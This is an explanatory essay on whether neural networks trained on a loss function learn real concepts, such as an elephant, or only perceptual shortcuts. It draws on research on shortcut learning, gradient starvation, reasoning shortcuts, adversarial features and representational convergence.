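# Can training on a loss function produce the concept of an elephant, or only the ability to recognise one?

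## What a loss function rewards and what having a concept requires

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of a thousand kinds of object. A training program starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce a number called the loss. The loss function calculates this number by scoring only the network's outputs on the training examples.

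Networks trained on a loss function can name the animals in photographs and write at length about them. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a network has acquired a concept of an elephant, comparable to that of a person who knows what an elephant is, or a perceptual proxy. A perceptual proxy is a cue or bundle of cues, such as grey wrinkled skin and a savannah background, that picks out elephants well enough for the task without representing what an elephant is. To judge which of these training can produce, we need to know what the loss rewards and what having a concept requires.

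### Learning from labelled pictures

A classifier is a network that assigns inputs to categories, and it needs examples that people have already sorted. The standard collection comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual object recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them by hand, making extensive use of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2010 edition held 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has a single correct label, so a picture of an elephant beside a jeep under a tree might be labelled only "elephant". The organisers chose the categories so that none contains another. A list that includes a kind of elephant therefore cannot include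 "mammal", and the labels do not indicate that an elephant is a mammal.

For each picture, the network computes a score for every category. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The table adapts a worked example from *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, using different animals. The picture shows an elephant, and there are only three categories.

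| Category | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Label | Probability minus label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rhinoceros | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0 | +0.21 |
| elephant | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 | 1 | −0.31 |
| cow | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy. For one picture it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

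loss = −log p(correct label)

With "elephant" as the label, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had written "cow", the loss for the same output would have been −log 0.10, or about 2.3. The loss is close to zero when the correct label gets a probability close to 1, and very large when the model is confidently wrong.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The last column of the table is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. It shows whether a small increase in each score would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. If we could change the scores directly, subtracting these amounts would make them 0.79, 2.51 and 0.20, raise the probability of "elephant" to 0.78, and lower the loss to about 0.25. But the scores depend on the network's weights, so the program uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how each weight affects the loss, then adjusts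 every weight slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with other pictures, many thousands of times.

The number of correct answers is a poor training target because a small change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, which gives gradient descent no gradient to follow. Cross-entropy does provide one, but it keeps falling after the network has every answer right. Dive into Deep Learning points out that in a simple one-layer classifier that already separates its training examples perfectly, multiplying all the weights by a constant above 1 drives the loss towards zero without moving the boundaries between categories. A lower loss can therefore mean more confidence with no change in what the network treats as an elephant.

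The labels also carry no information about which categories are alike. The program writes each label as a list of zeros with a single 1, and any two such lists are equally far apart, so "elephant" is as far from "rhinoceros" as it is from "teapot". If a trained network treats elephants and rhinoceroses as similar, it learned the similarity from the pictures.

To see whether the network has done more than memorise, researchers test it on pictures it was not trained on. For the ImageNet challenge, the organisers collected new photographs, using some of the same procedures as before, and kept the labels secret. A network that succeeds on such a test has generalised, but only to more pictures of the same sort, shaped by the same photographic habits and search engines. In 2011 the organisers added a task in which algorithms had to draw a box around the object as well as name it. Russakovsky and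 colleagues say its purpose was to test whether algorithms learn "the appearance of the target object itself rather than its image context".

### Learning from the next word

Language models don't need annotators because the text they train on already contains the right answers. The text is a long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The loss is again the negative logarithm of a probability, this time the one the model assigned to the token that came next.

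A classifier's labels contain nothing about lifespan, weight or death, but a loss for predicting text can reward knowledge of them. For example, a model that has learned something about how long elephants live can more easily continue a sentence that begins "The zoo's oldest elephant died last night at the age of", and ordinary prose is full of such sentences. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined thousands of concepts of everyday objects in large language models and found that language prediction alone can give rise to human-like representations of them. However, a model trained only on text has never received a photograph of an elephant as input, only the word "elephant" as a token among other tokens.

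### Why a low loss leaves the question open

Over a whole training set of n pictures x₁ to xₙ, with labels y₁ to yₙ, the loss is an average:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x₁) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ)]

where p(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for picture x. The inner workings of the network appear nowhere in this formula. Two networks that give the same probabilities on these n pictures have exactly the same loss, whatever happens inside them and whatever they would do with the next picture. Suppose that the elephant score in one network depends on skin texture, and in another on the outline of the body and trunk. As long as every elephant in the training set has both the skin and the outline, the two can score equally well. A bronze statue of an elephant would separate them. Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, and the design of a network makes some solutions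 easier to reach than others. These influences narrow the field, but none of them mentions elephants.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper found this problem in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. In each field, predictors that looked equivalent on the test could behave very differently in use. Held-out pictures from the same source therefore cannot show which of these predictors training has produced.

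*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats the point as nearly true by definition. The training objective estimates error on the training distribution, the range of situations from which the training examples come, so it leaves performance outside that range undetermined. The paper measures the severity of this problem by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions elsewhere. When that number is high, arbitrary and random factors strongly influence which solution training produces. A perceptual proxy that works on the training distribution but fails outside it is called a shortcut.

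A thought experiment in *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) shows that a system's score can be a poor guide to how it produces its answers. Two systems predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of real measurements, while EQUATION computes half the acceleration of gravity times the square of the time. On one assessment LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air friction. But only EQUATION can give an answer for a time that is missing from the table. Chen and colleagues use the case to distinguish people who think understanding consists in good performance from people who think good performance is only a sign of the right internal structure. Both groups have some reason to prefer EQUATION, the first because it generalises and the second because it contains the relationship between distance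 and time.

The argument from underspecification shows that a low loss does not guarantee that a network has the concept of an elephant. But it gives no reason to think the network lacks the concept, since a network that did represent what an elephant is would also score well. A more varied training set, with statues, drawings, calves and night photographs, also leaves fewer proxies that would achieve a low loss.

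### Four tests for having a concept

Whether a network's solution counts as a concept depends on what a concept is, and the literature on human concepts offers no agreed answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, internal items that stand for things and make up thoughts. Some philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, take concepts to be abilities, so that having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Others identify concepts with abstract objects, the meanings of words. For comparing machines with people, it is enough to draw on the first two views and define a concept as an internal representation that supports recognition, inference and combination with other concepts,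 and that can represent its instances correctly or incorrectly.

That definition leaves out consciousness by choice. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate conscious thoughts, which would rule out any system without conscious thoughts. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) deliberately adopts an undemanding account, in which having a concept requires neither consciousness nor mental states. Of these two accounts, Räz's is the one that experiments on networks can address.

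Even on generous accounts, having a concept requires more than sorting things correctly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of English speakers, who hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, to show that a mind can sort without a concept. Someone can hear an /r/ as an /r/ without having any representation of that sound to think with. Similarly, a network that sorts photographs of elephants from other photographs may have no representation of elephants to think with. Four tests, taken together, set a higher standard than correct sorting.

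The recognition test measures whether a system can identify elephants in unfamiliar forms, such as a line drawing, a silhouette, a newborn calf or a view from directly overhead. Unlike an ordinary held-out test, it involves distribution shift, meaning that the situations in use differ from those in training. Chen and colleagues note that researchers often treat failures of this sort, such as misclassifying a familiar object seen from an unusual angle, as failures of understanding. Requiring perfection would be unfair, because people mistake one animal for another in bad light and still keep their concepts. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the number of errors.

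The inference test concerns what follows from something being an elephant, such as that it is a mammal, is heavy and can die. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two ways to hold such information. A person may store a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, or may be disposed to move from one thought to another, as from "this is a whale" to "this is a mammal". A system that can recite "elephants are mammals" has shown that it stores the fact. It would show evidence of the disposition if, on learning that all mammals have a certain enzyme, it concluded without prompting that elephants have it.

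Combination is harder to define. The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the idea its best-known form in 1982, as the generality constraint. Clapp and Duhau examine it closely in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. Evans held that anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of. He pictured each thought as the point where two series cross. The thought that this elephant is asleep belongs to one series with the thoughts that this elephant is hungry and that this elephant is old, and to another with the thoughts that this dog is asleep and that this child is asleep. Someone who could think only that this elephant is asleep, as a fixed whole, would lack both the concept of an elephant and the concept of sleep.

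Evans meant this as a condition on theories of human thought. Later philosophers, including Peter Carruthers and Elisabeth Camp, turned it into a criterion for whether a creature has conceptual thought at all, which is the use that matters for machines. Clapp and Duhau warn that the criterion depends on what sort of ability counts, what it is to entertain a thought, and which recombinations the thinker must manage and how many. Strict answers to all three questions make the constraint implausible even for people, while lax answers make it close to trivial. Evans himself excluded combinations in which the property does not suit the subject, and he conceded that human thinking may only approximate the ideal. A picture classifier faces a more basic obstacle, because a list of category probabilities cannot express that an elephant is asleep. One can test its internal states for combination, or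 turn to a system with richer outputs, such as a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in text.

The last test is whether a system counts something as an elephant by what it is or by how it looks. When the psychologist Frank Keil told children about an animal that was born a skunk and came to look and behave like a cat, they reliably said it was still a skunk. Most adults and even children also judge that a dog remains a dog after surgery makes it look like a raccoon. By the same reasoning, an elephant in a perfect rhinoceros disguise is still an elephant, and a lifelike robot elephant is not one.

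A loss on labelled photographs can hardly reward a model for distinguishing an elephant from something that only looks like one. The annotators saw only the photographs, so their labels record what things look like. Text is different because people write about disguises, fakes and mistaken identity.

### What theories of concepts ask for

Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several accounts of what a concept contains, and the choice among them affects which test carries most weight.

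On the classical account, a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. If ELEPHANT works like this, inference is central to having the concept, because anyone who has it can infer each condition in the definition from "elephant". Knowing what elephants look like matters only if the definition mentions appearance. The account also easily explains how people combine concepts, since they form complex concepts by assembling simpler ones. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have produced very few successful definitions, and none without controversy. The account also fails to explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums, and classify apples as fruit faster.

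The prototype account, based on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, was built around such findings. On this account, a concept encodes the properties that members of a kind tend to have, and anything with enough of them counts as a member. For an elephant, these include a trunk, tusks, large ears and grey skin. The exemplar account replaces this summary with memories of particular instances, so that a person recognises an elephant by its likeness to elephants met before. Both accounts make recognition central, which supports the case that classifiers have concepts, since classifiers also compare new cases with what they have extracted from old ones. But judging by similarity would misclassify the dog that looks like a raccoon. The prototype account also has trouble explaining how concepts combine. People think of a pet fish as brightly coloured, although that property belongs to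 neither the prototype of a pet nor the prototype of a fish.

On the theory account, a concept gets its content from its place in a body of explanatory beliefs, much as a term does in a scientific theory. Children keep calling the altered dog a dog because they have a rudimentary biology in which hidden properties matter more than appearance. The central tests are whether a learner can draw inferences about a thing and whether it treats kind as more important than looks, so a network that could only recognise elephants would fall well short. A difficulty for the account is that if a person's whole theory of elephants fixes the concept, two people with different beliefs about elephants may not share it. There is also no obvious point at which a network's beliefs would be close enough to a person's for the two to share the concept.

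Many researchers now accept that people think with prototypes, exemplars and theories, using different ones on different occasions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science therefore reserves "concept" for the representation that refers to the kind, and "conception" for the information that goes with it. A network might have a good prototype of elephants but a poor theory of them, and a yes or no answer to whether it has the concept would hide that difference.

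### Extension and meaning in deep networks

The distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, links these theories to training. The extension is everything that falls under the concept, in this case all elephants. Räz applies the distinction to deep networks. On this account, labelled pictures give a network part of the extension, in the form of some elephants marked as such. The annotators could mark them because they already knew something about elephants, and that prior knowledge is the meaning. A network has the meaning to the extent that it represents inferential relations, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs, a head and fur. In these terms, the doubt about training is that many different meanings fit the part of the extension that the examples supply.

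Räz nonetheless thinks that networks learn something about meaning, because they can learn to detect categories that nobody labelled. In network dissection, researchers find the region of a picture that most strongly activates a single unit in the network, and compare it with regions that a separate program has marked as showing particular objects. When they examined a network trained to classify scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", they found a unit that responded to aeroplanes, although none of its training labels was "aeroplane". The network had apparently learned to use aeroplanes to recognise scenes, which is a relation between concepts and more than a list of instances.

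How much this proves depends on what the unit responds to. Räz observes that where people see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Researchers identify the unit's concept by looking at examples, but the examples fit more than one concept, just as they did for the network. An "elephant unit" in another network would raise the same doubt, which more pictures would reduce but not remove. Räz suggests combining several methods and using synthetic pictures, which let researchers vary one property at a time.

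### The views in dispute

Some researchers hold that training finds whichever working cue is easiest to learn, so a network that names elephants correctly has most likely learned a proxy. Their opponents reply that a network must acquire the concept if its training is broad enough, because no proxy can predict such varied examples as well as a representation of the real thing. A more philosophical objection is that no number of correct outputs makes an internal state mean "elephant", since reference depends on how the state is connected to the animals themselves. An intermediate view is that trained networks understand partially, with some of the abilities that make up a concept but not others.

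## The view that training finds the cheapest cue that works

Many different solutions can give a network a low loss, so the loss alone doesn't show which one it has found. Some researchers argue that training favours the solution that is easiest to learn, and that for elephants this is probably a perceptual proxy. The best-known version of this argument is in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020).

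Their simplest case is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, on the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or on position would sort these pictures correctly. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers tested it on pictures where position no longer depended on the object, it did no better than chance, so it had learned the positions. A person would have sorted by shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured that rule.

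Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a network that detects grass can do well, but it fails on a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using how common pneumonia was there. Geirhos and colleagues compare these cases to rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. They propose that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains the result just as well, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan devised for animals. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a network has the concept of an elephant, but it does not show that the network lacks it.

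### How learning slows once a cue fits

Suppose a training set has 500 pictures of elephants and 500 of other things. Grey wrinkled skin appears in 490 of the elephant pictures and in 5 of the others. A network that answers "elephant" whenever it detects such skin is right about 490 of the elephant pictures and 495 of the others, or 98.5% of the total.

A network that uses only this cue reaches its lowest loss when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. For pictures with skin, the probability of "elephant" is 490/495, or 0.990. For pictures without skin, it is 10/505, or 0.020. The average loss is then about 0.077, compared with 0.693 for a network that gives every picture a probability of 0.5. The last column of the table shows the gradient on the elephant output.

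| Pictures | Number | Probability of "elephant" | Probability minus label |
|---|---|---|---|
| elephant, skin visible | 490 | 0.990 | −0.010 |
| elephant, skin not visible | 10 | 0.020 | −0.980 |
| other, with grey wrinkled skin | 5 | 0.990 | +0.990 |
| other, without such skin | 495 | 0.020 | +0.020 |

Suppose the outline of a trunk is visible in all 500 elephant pictures and in no others, so that it predicts the label perfectly. The pressure to use the trunk is the sum of the gradients over the pictures that contain one. At the start of training, when every probability is 0.5, this sum is 500 × −0.5, or −250. Once the skin cue fits, it is 490 × −0.010 plus 10 × −0.980, or about −15. That is 6% of the starting pressure, and two thirds of it comes from ten unusual elephants. Learning has slowed but not stopped, and a large network can also reduce the remaining loss by memorising the exceptions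 one by one.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, named this effect gradient starvation. They proved a version of it for a simplified network trained on data in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. Suppose that skin is visible in every elephant picture and a trunk in one in ten, and that training stops when the network gives "elephant" a probability of 99.99% for each of those pictures. The network would then give "elephant" a probability of at most 72% when shown a trunk alone, even though only elephants have trunks. They also trained a network to tell dogs from cats using brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing.

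*Gradient Starvation* (2020), a later paper, ties the effect to cross-entropy. By its definition, skin starves trunk if making the skin cue stronger lowers the trained network's response to the trunk. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples. It also discusses a thought experiment in which a chess book marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can fit the book by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. Once it follows the arrows, its loss is close to zero, so almost no gradient is left to teach it chess, even though the book contains everything needed to learn it.

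### Why the easier cue can displace a better one

Starvation explains why a network may stop at the cue it learns first. To predict which cue that will be, we need to know what makes a cue easy to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. The researchers built datasets with one simple feature and several complex ones, then trained networks of several designs on them. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the complex features made no difference, which showed that the networks used only the simple feature.

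This result comes from artificial data, where researchers have put the features in themselves. They demonstrate the bias this way because, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, there is no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Nobody can, for example, list the features of an elephant photograph in order of simplicity.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Earlier work often conflated the two. In their experiments, one cue indicated the right label 90% of the time and another did so 85% of the time. When they made the less predictive cue 64 times stronger in the input, networks relied on it more than an ideal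 classifier would. Adding layers increased this bias, while networks without nonlinear units showed little of it.

They found a similar bias in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, using pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. The network relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more of the picture, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less well. Skin covers far more of most elephant photographs than the outline of a trunk does, so by this measure skin is the more available cue. Experiments that set texture against shape test this directly.

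Recent theory gives the argument some support but also limits it. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks, which are simple enough for exact results. Such networks learn a cue faster when most of the training examples share it, and they still give it more weight when training is over. Experiments with more complex networks, including ResNet-18, gave similar results.

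By contrast, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that the easy cue's advantage can be temporary. Their network learned to sort coloured digits by colour at first, and shape became dominant later. According to their theory, computing each update from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches, as engineers normally do, favours the correct feature. The proof assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, which is a strong assumption when the question is whether the network will develop the right feature at all.

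Small batches do not always prevent the problem in practice. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained four kinds of image network in batches on data with a misleading cue, such as a background that matched the species of bird. They then trained some layers on misleading pictures and others on clean ones to see where the damage arose. The early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading cue, and the deeper layers mostly by losing features that would have worked without it. A network that relies on a proxy may therefore have lost some of the better information, not just left it unused.

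### Right answers from wrong concepts

Researchers can make the argument exact for systems whose concepts they specify in advance. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network identifies concepts in an input, and explicit rules then derive an answer from them. Training usually scores only the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that reaches the lowest possible loss on the training set while its concepts differ from the true ones. More training cannot remove such a solution, because the loss cannot go any lower.

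The standard example uses pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a training set in which the network sees just four combinations:

0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

The network has to assign a number to each of the five digits, but the sums supply only four equations. Suppose that it reads every 0, 2 and 4 as one too high and every 6 and 8 as one too low. Each pair contains one digit from each group, so the errors cancel:

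1 + 5 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 3 + 7 = 10, 5 + 7 = 12

The network gets every answer right while misreading every digit. Shifting the readings by 2, 3, 4 or 5 works equally well and keeps them all between 0 and 9. Six solutions therefore have the same loss, but only one reads the digits correctly, and in the paper's experiments networks often learned a wrong one.

Marconato and colleagues count such solutions in general. Let g be a combination of true concepts, let rule(g) be the answer it produces, and let α be a way of replacing true concepts with other ones. Under simplifying assumptions:

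number of best solutions = number of maps α for which rule(α(g)) = rule(g) for every g in the training data

Mapping every concept to itself is always one solution, and any other solution is a reasoning shortcut. In one test, which used 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs for training, one system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

Even when the systems were shown all 100 pairs, between 83% and 100% of the successful runs, depending on the system, still took a shortcut. The figure fell to zero when the researchers also made the network read each digit separately. In another test, they kept the data limited but asked for the product of the digits as well as the sum, and the systems then read almost all the digits correctly.

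A few labels for the concepts themselves can also help. In the example with four sums, a single picture labelled "0" would rule out all five wrong solutions, as long as the network read other pictures of 0 the same way. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, gave a network one labelled image of each digit. If two digits are labelled only with their sum, 10, nine combinations fit, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and the network can choose between them by comparing the pictures with its labelled examples. It read 96% of the digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the combinations without labelled examples. The new method also searched the combinations differently, so the labels alone do not account for the whole gain.

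Without such labels, a system may have no basis for choosing among interchangeable solutions. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, treat these solutions as a symmetry of the problem and conclude that the system should divide its confidence equally among them. This does not change the accuracy of its answers.

A concept with the wrong meaning can cause errors when it is reused for another task. Marconato and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It could classify pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. If engineers put its network into an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would ignore pedestrians too. Similarly, a system that closes a gate whenever an elephant or a rhinoceros approaches could confuse the two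 animals and still operate the gate correctly, but it would be unreliable for counting elephants.

An ordinary network has no explicit list of concepts or rules, so the counting formula does not apply to it directly. Marconato and colleagues expect the problem to extend to fully neural systems that get few labels for their concepts, and most networks get no labels for their internal states.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

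A cue can also be easy for a network to use but invisible to a person. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a confident wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these changes work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls a feature useful if it correlates with the label. For an elephant classifier, let the label y be +1 for an elephant and −1 for anything else, and let f(x) be the strength of the feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

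To find out how much non-robust features matter, the researchers took pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to a different category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, these looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

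When the researchers chose the new categories at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they always replaced a given category with the same wrong one, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. The network still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the invisible alterations, and what it learned also applied to natural photographs.

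A faint pattern of pixels can reduce the loss as well as a trunk can, and the loss contains no penalty for using it. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Engineers have to change the training to discourage non-robust features, for instance by calculating the loss on whichever slightly altered version of each picture makes it highest.

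These patterns fit the definition of a perceptual proxy better than that of a shortcut, because they keep working on new natural photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is not sharp enough, or because the patterns are spread across the whole picture. If so, the fact that we can't see them is no evidence that they are mistakes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that many non-robust features are entangled with features that people recognise, so they may be more meaningful than they look. The experiment shows that networks can classify well using patterns no person would use, but not that they use only those patterns.

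### What the argument needs from the data

These results don't show that a network must learn a proxy. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that networks can acquire high-level abilities, and that what is easy to learn depends on the network's design, training data, loss and optimisation method. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have used position to separate the stars from the moons.

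Changing the loss can change which cues a network learns. *Gradient Starvation* reports an experiment with digits whose colour usually matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in the test. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits, so the best achievable score was 75%. A network scored 23.7% on the test when trained with ordinary cross-entropy, and 68.4% when trained with a penalty on large output scores. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colours, but this did not prevent it from learning the shapes too. The researchers used the test conditions to tune the penalty, which engineers usually cannot do. Lim and colleagues show that a cue shared by most examples can still dominate under such a penalty.

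The argument requires that some cue other than the concept predicts the label almost perfectly across the training distribution, that the network can extract this cue more easily than the alternatives, and that the pictures on which the cue fails are rare enough to have little effect on the loss. These conditions can all hold in real data. In a collection of celebrity photographs used to train networks to recognise blond hair, most blond people are women, and blond men make up only 0.85% of the pictures. A network in *Gradient Starvation* scored 94.6% overall but only 40.4% on blond men, its worst group.

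The elephant example changes greatly when the exceptions are common. Suppose that 250 of the 500 other pictures show rhinoceroses or other things with grey wrinkled skin. The skin cue now scores 74%, which is no longer good enough. After the network has learned it, the pressure to use the trunk is still about 175, down from 250 at the start. In the original data, it fell to 15. People who think that sufficiently broad data removes shortcuts can point to this result. But the outline of a trunk is also only a cue, and a network that relied on it would accept a bronze statue as an elephant and might miss an elephant photographed from behind. Adding those pictures to the training set would create pressure to learn something better, but the same argument would apply to whatever cue the network learned next.

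## The view that broad enough training forces the concept

Defenders of broad training think that a network stops replacing one cue with another once it is trained on different kinds of tasks. Grey wrinkled skin is enough to identify an elephant in most photographs, but it helps less in saying what the animal eats, little in predicting its next step, and hardly at all in continuing a story about a calf that has lost its mother. Each new task rules out solutions that worked only for the earlier ones. Eventually, on this view, the simplest remaining solution is to represent the animal itself, because all the answers depend on what the animal is and does.

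### How extra tasks eliminate proxies

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks with different training data and purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things; in this analogy, photographs of elephants and sentences about elephants are two kinds of shadow. Huh and colleagues measured how similarly different models group things and explain why models should become more alike.

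Their main explanation is the multitask scaling hypothesis. Let S₁ be the set of representations that are good enough for task 1, S₂ the set that are good enough for task 2, and so on. A network that must do N tasks needs a representation that belongs to all of these sets:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Adding a task can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it, and how much it shrinks depends on the task. A network that detects grey wrinkled skin and has also stored "eats grass and leaves" can both name the elephant and say what it eats, so adding the question about diet rules out very little. Predicting how this elephant will move when another one blocks its path rules out much more. The variety of the tasks therefore matters more than their number. Huh and colleagues regard next-word prediction as many tasks in one, and suggest that it constrains a representation more than a single task such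 as ImageNet classification does.

They add that larger networks are more likely to contain the best representation among their possible solutions, and that training favours simple solutions among those that remain. The same preference for simplicity leads a network to learn a proxy when training is narrow. The two sides can therefore agree about how training works but disagree about which solution is simplest when training is broad.

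A smaller set of solutions could still consist entirely of proxies. To find out what would remain, Huh and colleagues analysed an idealised world, a sequence of events that a learner observes through pictures or through words. The learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Its loss is lowest when the similarity it assigns to two observations a and b equals, up to a constant:

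log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose elephants appear in 1% of scenes, waterholes in 2%, and both together in 0.1%. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.02% of scenes, so they appear together 5 times as often as chance predicts, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.6. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in text, so a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on text end up with the same similarities.

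Real observations do not correspond so neatly to the world. A photograph rarely reveals an elephant's exact age, and most sentences about elephants leave out the wrinkles. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not strictly cover such cases, and that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts than with a model of reality. Even in the idealised world, the learner acquires a pattern of similarities, which is less than a concept because it does not settle whether an elephant in a perfect rhinoceros disguise is still an elephant.

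Other papers describe the role of variety more precisely. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) concludes from a theorem that networks converge on a shared representation when their tasks together cover every dimension of the underlying data. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports a controlled test in which the "world" was the coordinates of 5,075 cities and the training data came from seven geometric tasks. Different tasks gave networks differently shaped internal maps of the cities. Training on several tasks made the maps similar, even for networks that had no task in common.

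In the same experiment, however, when the researchers taught the networks about new cities, some of the tasks kept the networks from adding those cities to their existing map and made the networks generalise worse, even though the original training had covered all seven tasks. Similarly, a network might represent the elephants in its training data well but fail to connect that representation with a species it learns about later.

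### Summaries that different learners would share

The researcher John Wentworth makes a stronger claim about the world itself, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn to use roughly the same ones. If "elephant" is such a summary, a network would learn the human concept by learning to predict the world, without being taught it.

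One argument for this view is based on how quickly people learn words. A one-megabyte image contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a rule for "contains an elephant" must give an answer for each. Picking out an arbitrary rule from labelled examples alone would take about as many examples as there are images. *Natural Latents*, an informal essay on the hypothesis, notes that people usually learn such a word from one to five examples. Most of the learning must therefore happen before the label is given, when the learner notices patterns that other people notice too. This suggests that, for a network, the label "elephant" may only name a category that the network has already found.

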